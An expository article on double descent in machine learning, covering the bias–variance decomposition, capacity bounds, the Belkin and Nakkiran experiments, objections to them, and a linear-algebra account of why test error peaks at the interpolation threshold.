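# Double descent and why classical learning theory did not anticipate deep learning

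## What classical learning theory said about model size

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error on new data changes with the model's size. As the model grows, the error falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues coined the name in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019). The second fall surprised people because they had learned that a model too large for its data predicts badly, and that enlarging it further makes matters worse. That lesson was based on an algebraic identity about average error and a family of theorems that cap a model's error using a measure of its flexibility. Both are mathematically correct, but how much they imply about large models depends on conditions that introductory courses tend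 to pass over.

### Prediction from examples

Nearly all of this theory concerns supervised learning, in which a practitioner has n examples, each an input x with a label y, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it, or the size of a house and its price. The practitioner wants a rule that predicts the label of a new input, and picks a family of candidate rules, called a model, whose members differ only in the values of adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a polynomial of degree d has d + 1. A neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, can have billions. Training is the search for parameter values that bring the predictions close to the known labels, usually by minimizing an average penalty such as the squared difference between prediction and label.

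Training error is a model's average error on the examples used to fit it, and test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. Users of a model care about its test error, but a training procedure can act only on the training error. Belkin and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty of the subject to this mismatch.

Label noise makes the mismatch worse. Some labels are wrong or partly random because an instrument drifts or an annotator marks a cat as a dog, and experimenters sometimes corrupt labels on purpose to study the effect. A model interpolates the data when it reproduces every training label exactly, noise included, so it also fits errors that will not recur in new examples. Overfitting usually means following the sample more closely than the pattern behind it, and underfitting means missing the pattern. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep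 learning* that people often use "overfitting" to mean both a suspiciously close fit and the poor predictions that supposedly follow from it. This usage assumes a link between the two that should be left open. Regularization is any device that makes training prefer simpler solutions, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early.

Polynomials are the standard illustration. In teaching slides from LMU Munich, a straight line has a mean squared training error of 0.036 and clearly underfits. A cubic has an error of 0.003 and looks about right. A degree-9 polynomial has an error of 0.001, but the lecturers judge that it clearly overfits. Anyone who chose the degree by training error would choose the highest available. Gardos's (2026) lecture notes for a data-science course also show test error. Training error falls to zero as the degree rises, but the error on freshly generated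 points is lowest for a cubic.

### Bias, variance and noise

Classical theory explains why a polynomial of intermediate degree works best by considering all the fits that the same procedure would produce on different samples.

Fix an input x. The best possible prediction there, in the sense of least expected squared error, is the average label at x; call it f(x). Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, note that one can then always write a label as y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε averages to zero, simply by defining ε as the difference. Let σ² be the variance of this noise. Now imagine drawing a training set at random, fitting the model to it and recording the prediction h(x). A different training set would give a different h(x). Over many draws the predictions have an average, m(x). The error on a new label is then a sum of three pieces:

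y − h(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − h(x)]

Square this and average over the noise in the new label and over the draw of the training set. The squares of the three pieces survive and the cross terms vanish. They vanish because the new noise averages to zero and has no connection with the training set, because f(x) − m(x) is a fixed number, and because m(x) − h(x) averages to zero by the definition of m(x). What remains, with E for the average over training sets, is

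expected squared error = [f(x) − m(x)]² + E[(h(x) − m(x))²] + σ²

These terms are the squared bias, the variance and the irreducible noise. Bias is the error of the average fitted model. Variance is the spread of the fitted models around their average. If training is random, as when a neural network starts from random weights, the average is also taken over random seeds. No choice of model can reduce the noise term, σ².

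Course notes from EPFL illustrate bias and variance with 200 training sets. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias, which more data does not remove. A polynomial of degree 10 fitted to 20 points has high variance, meaning that its prediction at a given input varies greatly between training sets, but more data does help with this. *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models* (Frei, Muthukumar and Yang, 2023) gives an example of a less flexible model, a parabola fitted to 20 noisy points. The parabola cannot match the shape of the true curve, but it hardly changes when the noise changes. A cubic is in between, flexible enough to follow the true curve but with only four coefficients for the noise to affect.

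For least squares, the method behind these polynomial fits, the variance can be calculated exactly. If the n inputs are fixed and only the noise in the labels varies, the noise is a vector with n independent components, each of variance σ². A least-squares fit with p parameters projects the vector of labels onto a p-dimensional space, which keeps the noise in p directions and removes the rest. The variance of the fit, averaged over the n inputs, is therefore pσ²/n. With 20 points, a parabola keeps 15% of the noise variance, a cubic 20% and a polynomial of degree 10 55%. A polynomial of degree 19 has 20 coefficients, so it passes through every point and keeps all the noise.

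Each extra parameter therefore adds the same amount of variance, whether or not it helps describe the curve. This is one of the clearest arguments against large models in classical statistics. But the formula pσ²/n applies only when the equations for the coefficients have a unique solution, as Neal (2019) states in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a master's thesis about how textbooks present the subject. When p exceeds n, the equations have infinitely many solutions. The model is then overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, and the variance depends on which exact fit the training procedure returns.

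### The U-shaped curve

In the textbook account, test error varies with model size because squared bias and variance do. As a model grows, its squared bias falls, quickly at first and then hardly at all once little systematic error remains, while its variance rises. Their sum falls to a minimum and then climbs, so a plot of test error against model size is U-shaped. Practitioners concluded that they should look for the "sweet spot" at the bottom of the U, either by choosing a model of the right size or by regularizing a larger one.

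Neal traces the idea of a bias-variance tradeoff back to 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander described it as an "uncertainty principle". It reached neural-network research mainly through a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman, Élie Bienenstock and René Doursat, who decomposed error into bias and variance and wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They applied this to network width, arguing that a network with very few hidden units would probably be biased, while one with a great many would risk a large error from variance.

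The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds for every model under squared error, including models whose test error only falls as they grow, so it does not imply a tradeoff between bias and variance. Neal makes this point, as does Recht (2025) in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, who adds that no mathematical law forces one term up when the other goes down, and nothing prevents both from being zero.

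Suppose, for example, that the labels have no noise and the true curve is a cubic. A parabola fitted to a few random points has bias, because it is the wrong shape, and variance, because the best fit depends on which points are in the sample. A cubic fitted to four or more distinct points always recovers the true curve, so adding one parameter removes both the bias and the variance.

A U-shaped curve requires the further assumption that, past some size, variance keeps rising and does so faster than squared bias falls. The steady rise in variance has been proved for least squares with noisy labels and fewer parameters than examples. For most other methods, it is an observed pattern. Neal collects observations for smoothing splines, decision trees of varying size, and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts by averaging the labels of the k training examples closest to the new input. The evidence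 for these methods seems good, but several of them vary a smoothing setting rather than the number of parameters. They therefore only indirectly support a claim about parameter counts in neural networks, where Neal judges that the evidence was never strong.

A smaller gap is that the bias-variance tradeoff became standard teaching for classification, even though the usual classification error measures don't split into a sum of bias and variance as cleanly as squared error does.

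### Capacity bounds

The second support comes from statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. The theory assumes only that the examples are independent draws from a single source, and it limits how far a model's training error can be from its error on new data.

If a rule is fixed before anyone sees the data, its training error is an average over n independent examples and settles near its true error as n grows. But training uses the data to select a rule with low training error, and some of that low error is probably due to luck. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to control the gap between training and test error for every rule in the family at once. The guarantee then holds for whichever rule training selects. A theorem of this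 kind, which caps test error at training error plus a penalty for complexity, is called a generalization bound.

For one fixed classifier and n training examples, the chance that training error and test error differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For a finite family of M classifiers, the chance that at least one has a gap that large is at most M times that. If this bound is set to 5%, then with 10,000 examples and a million classifiers, there is at least a 95% chance that every gap is below about 0.03, or three percentage points. With a billion classifiers, the figure rises only to about 0.035, because it depends on M only through its logarithm.

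A model with real-valued parameters contains infinitely many rules, so theorists needed a measure other than the number of rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the labelings that a family of rules can produce on a finite set of points. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of lines is three. If a family has a finite VC dimension, the number of labelings it can produce grows only polynomially with the sample size once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, and this number of labelings can replace M.

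A model with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. Zhao gives the classic example, which classifies a number x by the sign of sin(ax), where a is the only parameter. A fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points. In neural networks, however, VC dimension does rise with the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues report that for networks built from piecewise-linear units, a common type, the largest VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers. The bound on the gap between training and test error scales roughly as the square root of VC dimension divided by n, the number of training examples. It therefore becomes informative only when the examples outnumber the parameters, which matched the older advice from least squares.

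Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, because it looks at typical samples from the actual source where VC dimension looks at the worst arrangement of points. Toss a coin for each training example to assign it +1 or −1. Then find the rule in the family whose pattern of errors lines up best with the tosses. The strength of that best match, averaged over tosses and over samples, is the Rademacher complexity of the family's errors. If a family can match pure chance closely, its success in matching the real labels is weak evidence that it has found anything. The theorem, in the form that Zhao gives, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the family satisfies

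test error ≤ training error + 2 × Rademacher complexity + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The last term shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, it is about 0.014.

If a family is flexible enough to produce every labeling of the sample, then however the coins land, some rule in it errs on exactly the examples marked +1. Those are about half the sample, so the complexity is about one half and twice the complexity is about one. The theorem then bounds test error by training error plus about one, which is true but uninformative because no error rate can exceed one. Uninformative bounds like this turned out to be common with large neural networks.

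These bounds also lead to a U-shaped curve. One can arrange a rich family of models into nested classes of growing complexity, fit the data within each, and keep the class with the smallest sum of training error and complexity penalty. Bartlett and colleagues present a theorem that this method does about as well as the best of the available bounds allows. As the classes grow, training error falls and the penalty rises, so their sum typically has a minimum in the middle. The curve looks just like the one from bias and variance, but it plots an upper bound on test error, and test error itself may follow a different path below it.

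Capacity theory splits error into the shortfall of the best rule in the family (approximation error) and the further loss from having to choose a rule using limited data (estimation error). Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, reject the common claim that this is the same as the bias–variance split. Bias concerns the average of many fits, which need not coincide with the best rule in the family.

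### Theorem, bound and rule of thumb

Classical teaching about model size mixed a few proved equalities, some proved upper bounds and a lot of practical advice. These can fail in different ways, so it helps to treat them separately.

The bias–variance decomposition and the variance formula for least squares are theorems, so an experiment that meets their conditions cannot contradict them. Experiments on overparameterized models cannot contradict the variance formula either, because they do not meet its conditions.

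A capacity bound is a theorem, but it establishes only an upper limit, and a model's actual error may be far lower. Bartlett and colleagues also show that for any method of choosing a classifier from a family, there is some source of data on which the method does worse than the family's best classifier by an amount on the order of the square root of VC dimension over n. The bound therefore can't be improved by much in the worst case. It can still be loose in practice, because the data need not be the worst case and training need not select the classifier with the largest gap between training and test error. Proving that a large model will have high test error would require a lower bound for the cases that arise in practice, and as Neal observes, the classical upper bounds do not provide one.

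Textbook authors knew that the bounds were loose. Neal quotes a passage in which Yaser Abu-Mostafa and two co-authors concede this about the VC bound, but add that it tends to be "equally loose" for different models and so remains useful for comparing them. This is a reasonable guess from experience, but no theorem supports using it to infer how test error changes with model size. If the bound were equally loose for all models, test error would rise with model size whenever the bound did.

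The best-known statement about interpolation comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, where Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman wrote that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin and colleagues cite this sentence as the textbook corollary of the U-shaped curve and describe it as still widely accepted in 2019. Bartlett and colleagues find the same advice about noisy data in most classical texts and call it a "rule of thumb". Recht remembers stronger versions from a first machine-learning class twenty years earlier, including that high-capacity models do not generalize and that good test error requires regularization.

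The textbook sentence would be false without the word "typically", as an example in the LMU slides shows. Any fitted model can be modified to store its training examples and return the stored label whenever an input exactly matches one of them. Training error then drops to zero, provided no input occurs twice with different labels. Predictions on all other inputs stay the same, so test error barely changes if exact repeats are rare. The lecturers call the procedure unreasonable, but it shows that zero training error alone does not determine test error, and that the maxim's reliability depends on which models people fit and how they fit them.

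## The experiments that found a second fall in test error

Testing what happens beyond an exact fit requires a family of models ranging from far too small for the data to far larger than necessary, each trained until it fits as closely as it can. Belkin and colleagues did this with several families of simple, small-scale models in the paper that named double descent. A few months later, *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported similar curves for the kinds of networks used in practice to classify photographs and translate text. The peak is sharpest in the simple models, but the deep networks are better evidence that it is relevant to deep learning.

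### Random features on handwritten digits

The clearest curve comes from a model called random Fourier features, a two-layer network whose first layer never changes. The experimenter draws N random vectors v₁, …, v_N and keeps them. Each vector turns an input x into one feature, the value at x of a wave whose direction and frequency depend on the vector. The model's output is a weighted sum of these features,

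h(x) = a₁φ(x; v₁) + a₂φ(x; v₂) + … + a_Nφ(x; v_N), where φ(x; v) = e^(i⟨v, x⟩)

and training chooses only the coefficients a₁ to a_N. Finding them is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve exactly, so the shape of the curve can't be the fault of a search that got stuck.

Belkin and colleagues fitted this model to 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model had ten outputs, one per digit, each with its own N coefficients. Training brought each output as close as possible to 1 on images of its digit and to 0 on all other images. With more than 10,000 features, the model was overparameterized and could fit the training images exactly in many ways. The researchers chose the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

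For small N, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, the smallest model that could fit the data exactly, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Adding features past that point quickly reduced the error to below the lowest point of the U. As N grows without limit, the model approaches a kernel machine, an older method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. This limit can be computed directly, and its test error was lower than that of the model at any finite N.

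The size of the coefficients also peaked at 10,000 features and shrank as N increased further. Belkin and colleagues also fit a curve to ten points on a plane, using a different kind of random feature. The curve passes through all ten points with either 40 or 4,000 features, but with 4,000 it is visibly smoother, and a scaled measure of its coefficients drops from about 695 to about 159.

Handwritten digits are an easy problem, but the curve had the same shape on four other datasets of 10,000 examples each: small photographs, pictures of house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts. Error peaked at 10,000 features each time. In a synthetic problem with 256 training points, it peaked at 256 features whether the labels were noisy or clean. The curves for real data each come from a single run, because repeats gave nearly the same result.

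### A trained network and a forest

In an ordinary neural network, training adjusts every layer. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. Training this way can end with a poor fit, particularly in a small network, which makes the double descent curve harder to see.

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so each hidden unit has 784 weights and one constant. Each of the ten outputs has one weight per hidden unit and one constant. A network with H hidden units therefore has

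785H + 10(H + 1) = 795H + 10 parameters.

Each of the 4,000 training images has a target for each of the ten outputs, which makes 40,000 target numbers. If a network needs about one parameter per target number, the threshold should be where 795H + 10 = 40,000, or H ≈ 50.3. A network with 50 hidden units falls just short, with 39,760 parameters, and one with 51 has 40,555. The observed threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, where test error peaked before falling a second time. The random-feature results fit the same rule, because 10,000 features with ten coefficients each make 100,000 coefficients for 100,000 targets.

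A network with fifty hidden units is tiny, but the rule puts the threshold much higher for large datasets. For ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, the threshold would be about a billion parameters. Belkin and colleagues pointed out that many networks trained on ImageNet were smaller than that. They thought the classical U-shaped curve described those networks better, so they were not claiming that every successful network of the time lay beyond the peak.

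They reported the same pattern for decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and give one prediction for each final group, or leaf. On 10,000 digits, they allowed a single tree more and more leaves until it fit the data, then added more trees and averaged their predictions to make a random forest. Test error peaked near the point where they began adding trees, then fell. The horizontal axis of their plot switches from counting leaves to counting trees near that peak, and *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) attributes the double descent in the plot to this switch.

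### Model size in deep networks

Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of three kinds of network. Two were convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image. One was a plain five-layer network, and the other was ResNet-18, a standard deeper design with shortcuts between layers. Successive stages of each had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, so the number of weights grows roughly as k². The plain network has about 1.56 million weights at k = 64. For ResNet-18, they varied k from 1 to 64, its standard width. They trained both convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes.

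The remaining architecture was the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The experimenters used a six-layer version for translation and varied the length of the vectors it uses to represent words. The training data were 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks and 200,000 English–French pairs from another standard collection.

In many of the image runs, the researchers gave 5% to 20% of the training examples a random wrong label. They fixed these labels before training so that a network could memorize them. Training was very long, lasting either 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, or 500,000 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent. Most runs had no penalty on large weights.

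With noisy labels, the test error of ResNet-18 fell as the network widened, rose to a peak near the width where training error reached zero, and then fell again. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, using CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and found the first minimum at width 4 and the peak at width 10. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the standard network, at width 64, has about 40 times as many weights as the one at the peak.

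The stronger evidence in the 2019 paper is that the peak moved with the threshold, since a single peak near a single threshold could be a coincidence. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images) all make a dataset harder to fit exactly, and each moved both the threshold and the peak toward larger models.

Whether a peak appeared depended heavily on the setting. The table condenses Nakkiran and colleagues' summary of their main experiments.

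| Network and data | Added label noise | Peak as size grows? | Peak as training continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent | 0% | no | no |
| Same | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| Plain convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 0% | yes | not reported |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | no | no |
| Same | 5% | yes | not reported |
| Same | 10%, 15%, 20% | yes | yes |
| Plain convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
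| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| Same | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| Transformer, both translation tasks | 0% | yes | no |

For ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, test error flattened around the threshold, and adding noise turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100 and in machine translation, a peak appeared without any added noise. In their blog post, Nakkiran and colleagues describe the peak without added noise as "much smaller and easy to miss".

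### Training time

A network fits more of its training examples as training goes on, so a large enough network passes through its own interpolation threshold during training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can peak as this happens. They called this epoch-wise double descent and believed that nobody had proposed it before.

"Deep Double Descent" compared three sizes of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The smallest network never came close to fitting the training data, and its test error fell throughout training. The medium-sized network only just fit the data by the end, and its test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. The large network's test error fell, rose as the network approached an exact fit, and then fell again. The same pattern appeared with another optimizer and with three schedules for the size of the training steps.

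Following the common advice to stop training when test error starts to rise can produce a worse network than training to the end. In some runs with 10% label noise, test error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum. With heavier noise, it may not fall back that far. In *Reproducing deep double descent*, stpn, a newcomer to machine learning, repeated the ResNet-18 experiment at seven widths. The larger networks got worse at around 100 to 300 epochs. With 10% noise they later beat their earlier best, but with 20% noise they never got back to it.

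Label noise seems to matter more for double descent over training time than over model size. None of the noiseless settings in the 2019 summary has a peak in test error over training time, even where there is one over model size. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also reports no epoch-wise double descent with clean labels, and a dip in test accuracy that deepens as label noise rises from 10% to 20%.

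### Dataset size

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that more training data can make a model perform worse, although practitioners and classical statisticians had agreed that more data is better. They trained transformers of many sizes on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples from the German–English collection and measured test performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the correct next word. Over a range of intermediate sizes, the transformers trained on 18,000 samples had higher perplexity than those trained on 4,000.

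Plotting test loss against model size shows how this can happen. Extra data lowers the curve as a whole, but it also shifts the peak to the right, because a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit. A model that could easily fit 4,000 samples may only just be able to fit 18,000, in which case the extra data moves it from the right of the peak onto the peak. Very small and very large models are away from the peak with either dataset, and more data helped them.

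More training data usually did not make test error worse. For plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with label noise, the two effects roughly cancelled, and over a range of model sizes, four times as much data brought no improvement. Random Fourier features fitted to pictures of clothing show this harm in its simplest form. With the number of features fixed at 1,000, test error peaks when the number of training examples is also about 1,000. In the translation experiment, the harm disappeared when the experimenters judged each transformer at its best point in training instead of at the end. They had not seen more data hurt in any setting when training was stopped at the best point, though they knew of no reason why it could not.

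In their blog post, Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their results rule out two general claims theorists might have hoped to prove. The first is that if gradient descent succeeds with a network of a given width, it will do at least as well with a slightly wider one. The second is that if it succeeds with n examples, it will do at least as well with n + 1.

### Effective model complexity

To cover size, training time and data with a single idea, Nakkiran and colleagues needed a measure of capacity that depends on how one trains a model as well as on its parameter count. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit to nearly zero training error. In symbols, for a procedure T, a source of data D and a small tolerance ε,

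EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples drawn from D ≤ ε }

The average is over random training sets of size n. "Procedure" includes the architecture, the optimizer and the number of steps, so training longer raises effective complexity even though the number of weights stays the same. For random Fourier features, effective complexity equals the number of features.

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot account for the position of the peak, because it depends on the true labels and the length of training, and neither measure takes these into account. Effective complexity falls when labels are noisy, because random errors are harder to fit than a real pattern. This matches the shift of the peak toward larger models.

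Their hypothesis concerns any natural source of data and any training procedure based on neural networks. It compares effective complexity with n, the actual number of training examples:

- If effective complexity is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that increases it will lower test error.
- If effective complexity is sufficiently larger than n, any change that increases it will also lower test error.
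- If the two are about equal, a change that increases effective complexity may lower test error or raise it.

The whole rising side of the classical U therefore lies, under this hypothesis, in a "critical interval" around the threshold. The hypothesis also implies that practitioners should expect small changes to have unpredictable effects when their model can only just fit its training data.

Nakkiran and colleagues call this statement informal. They had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1, which is a loose standard when labels are noisy. If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier that has learned the true pattern perfectly and memorized none of the errors will have a training error of 10%, and will already count as fitting the data. They also had no definition of "sufficiently" smaller or larger, and did not fully understand what determines the width of the critical interval. If test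 error rises at an unexpected size, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the interval was wider than anyone thought. And because measuring effective complexity requires training models, researchers cannot use the hypothesis to locate the peak in advance.

It makes a firm prediction only for models far from the threshold, and a later result counts against that prediction. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that when label noise is high enough relative to dataset size, test error eventually rises again as networks widen. Because of this "final ascent", an intermediate width works best. The claim that greater complexity always helps well beyond the threshold therefore seems too strong, at least for very noisy data.

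### Objections to the experiments

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, read Belkin's paper when it was new and did not believe it. Shah later explained why in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of recent research, and the most damaging reason concerns the two-layer network. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network with the weights of a smaller trained network and gave random values only to the added units. They did this to make training error fall steadily as networks grew. Above the threshold, they started every network from random weights, so the results on the two sides of the peak came from different procedures.

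Reusing weights made a large difference. By Shah's reading of the plots, test accuracy at the threshold was about 80% with reused weights and about 85% without, and the squared error on test data was about 0.55 with reuse and 0.35 without. Shah guessed that the inherited units already handled most digits, which left the new ones to memorize the exceptions. Belkin and colleagues had published the curve without reuse themselves and considered its double descent "clearly discernible", but Shah thought the small peak that remained could be noise.

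Later reruns mostly support Shah on this point. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST digits without reusing weights. With clean labels, test error fell as width increased. With 10% or 20% of labels randomized, a clear peak appeared. Their networks reached nearly zero training error at about 15 hidden units, or roughly 12,000 parameters, far below Belkin's 40,000. This is likely because they used a different loss function and counted classification errors, so a network only had to rank the correct digit highest rather than match ten target numbers per image. In *Analyzing the Double Descent Phenomenon for FCNNs*, a project at the University of Ulm, josch14 kept Belkin's squared error and also found that label noise brought out the peak, while weight reuse did not do so effectively. Belkin's trained network alone is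 therefore weak evidence for a peak with clean labels.

Shah also objected that in the other experiments the learning method changes at the threshold. Forests start to average over many trees there, and random Fourier features start to use the minimum-norm rule, which is a form of regularization. Both averaging and regularization are known to help. The objection seems right about the forests but less so about the random features. The minimum-norm rule picks the smallest of the best-fitting sets of coefficients, and below the threshold there is only one such set. The same rule therefore applies at every size, but it only makes a difference once there are several best fits. Belkin and colleagues also note that when only the last layer learns, gradient descent started from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution without anyone imposing the rule.

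None of these complaints applies to the deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues started them all from random weights and used the same procedure at every width, and the peak still appeared. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that these experiments "convinced me that I was wrong", but warned that the effect might not carry over to networks as people normally use them. Shah was cautious mainly because most of the deep-network results needed label noise, with wrong labels for 10 to 20% of the training set.

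Nakkiran and colleagues answer that noise is only a convenient way of making a problem harder for the model. Suppose a fixed rule, too complicated for the network to learn, determines which labels are changed. A perfect predictor could then get every label right, but the network would face the same difficulty as with random noise, and its test error should follow the same curve. On this view, the peak depends on a mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, and added noise is one source of that mismatch. The peaks on clean CIFAR-100, in translation and in Belkin's noiseless synthetic problem support this. But Shah found it unclear what such a mismatch means for a deep network, and the 2019 paper does not give a way to measure it.

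Even standard datasets treated as clean contain some labeling mistakes. Gu and colleagues found a peak in test error for plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without adding any label noise, in a setting close to one where Nakkiran and colleagues had found no peak. They suggest that existing labeling errors in CIFAR-10 are responsible, but they did not test this by correcting the labels, and their training schedule was also different.

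These experiments also differ from ordinary practice in the length of training and the size of the networks. Somepalli and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs to reproduce the peak, compared with 100 in most of their other experiments. Stopping each run when its test error is lowest often removes the peak, although Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. The peak for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is near width 10 even with 20% label noise, so anyone who trains the standard network on that dataset is well past it.

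## Why error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

The peak appears even in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features and statisticians can calculate test error exactly. Rohin Shah gives an example in the Alignment Newsletter with two features and two training examples. The true weights are (1, 1), so the correct label of an input is the sum of its two features. Noise has raised the label of the first training input, (−1, 3), from 2 to 3 and lowered the label of the second, (0, 1), from 1 to 0. Only one pair of weights fits both noisy labels. The second example requires the second weight to be 0, and the first example then requires the first weight to be −3. For the new input (1, 0), these weights predict −3 instead of 1, an error of 4, although each training label was off by only 1.

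The fitted weights move closer to the true weights if we either remove an example or add one. With (−1, 3) alone, infinitely many pairs of weights fit exactly, and the smallest is (−0.3, 0.9). Its squared distance from the true weights is 1.7, compared with 17 for (−3, 0). If we instead add a third example, (1, 0) with its correct label of 1, no weights fit all three labels. The closest fit is about (0.64, 1.09), at a squared distance of 0.14 from the true weights.

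### One exact fit, then infinitely many

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs and whose p columns are the features, and let y be the vector of labels. Least squares looks for the weights w that make Xw as close as possible to y. If no feature is a combination of the others on the training inputs, which requires p ≤ n, the answer is unique:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

With more features than examples, this formula fails. The matrix XᵀX has p rows and p columns, but its rank is at most n, so it has no inverse. If the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. The minimum-norm solution is

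w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

which inverts an n-by-n matrix instead. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written X⁺, covers both cases, so one can write w = X⁺y for any number of features.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that gradient descent started from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds to the weights a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xw), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. With small enough steps, they converge to a least-squares solution. Only one exact fit is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every other exact fit adds to it a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, which increases the norm by Pythagoras's theorem.

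The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on its starting point and on the scale of the features. Given only the example (−1, 3), gradient descent from zero stops at (−0.3, 0.9). From (3, 1) it would stop at (2.7, 1.9), which also fits exactly but has about twelve times the squared norm. Doubling a feature halves the weight needed for the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution gives that feature more influence.

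Past the threshold, adding features cannot increase the smallest weight norm needed to fit a given set of labels exactly. Any exact fit with p features is still an exact fit with p + 1 if the new weight is zero, and the extra feature may allow a fit with a smaller norm. This agrees with the experiments on random Fourier features, where the coefficients were largest at the threshold and then shrank.

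### How a little noise becomes a large error

The singular value decomposition of X shows where the large weights come from. It finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of inputs, each with a singular value s₁, s₂, … that measures how far the training inputs spread along that direction. Each direction also has a matching pattern u₁, u₂, … across the training examples, which records where each example lies along it. Suppose the labels are y = Xβ + e, where β is the best possible set of weights and e is whatever β leaves unexplained. In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) show that for p ≤ n, the prediction at a new input x differs from that of the best weights by

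sum over r of (1/s_r) × (x · v_r) × (u_r · e)

Error peaks because the pseudoinverse X⁺ amplifies noise when it divides by small singular values of the training inputs X. The fitted weights are w = X⁺y = β + X⁺e, where y is the labels, β is the true weights and e is the label noise. If the inputs barely vary along some direction, only a very large weight along it can reproduce a given pattern in the labels, so the fit acquires that large weight when the noise contains such a pattern.

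When p > n, there is one more term. The training inputs span only n of the p dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution loses the part of β that lies outside them. This loss cannot exceed the length of β, so it cannot cause a spike. (Some of the formulas that Schaeffer and colleagues print for this case contain (XᵀX)⁻¹, which does not exist there, but the sum above is right if X⁺ replaces it.)

In Shah's example, the singular values are about 3.3 and 0.3. The training inputs spread widely along (−1, 3.3) and very little along the perpendicular direction, (3.3, 1). These two vectors have the same length, so we can compare predictions at them. The fitted weights predict 3.0 at (−1, 3.3), where the correct answer is 2.3, and −9.9 at (3.3, 1), where the correct answer is 4.3.

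The classical variance formula pσ²/n does not show this blow-up because it averages the variance of the predictions over the training inputs. At p = n it equals only σ². A badly wrong weight along a direction in which the training inputs hardly vary adds little error on those inputs, but it can add much more on new inputs that vary more along that direction.

### Why the threshold has the smallest singular values

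Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, prove a theorem that accounts for both sides of the peak. A new feature adds a column to X. If this column is not a linear combination of the existing ones, X gains a nonzero singular value no larger than its previous smallest. If it is, X gains no new nonzero singular value, and the smallest nonzero one grows or stays the same.

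With n training examples, at most n features can be linearly independent on the training inputs. In a typical problem, the first n features are independent and each later one is a linear combination of them on those inputs. The smallest singular value therefore shrinks until the number of features p reaches n, and grows afterwards. The theorem does not depend on the labels, so one can predict where the peak will be before collecting any.

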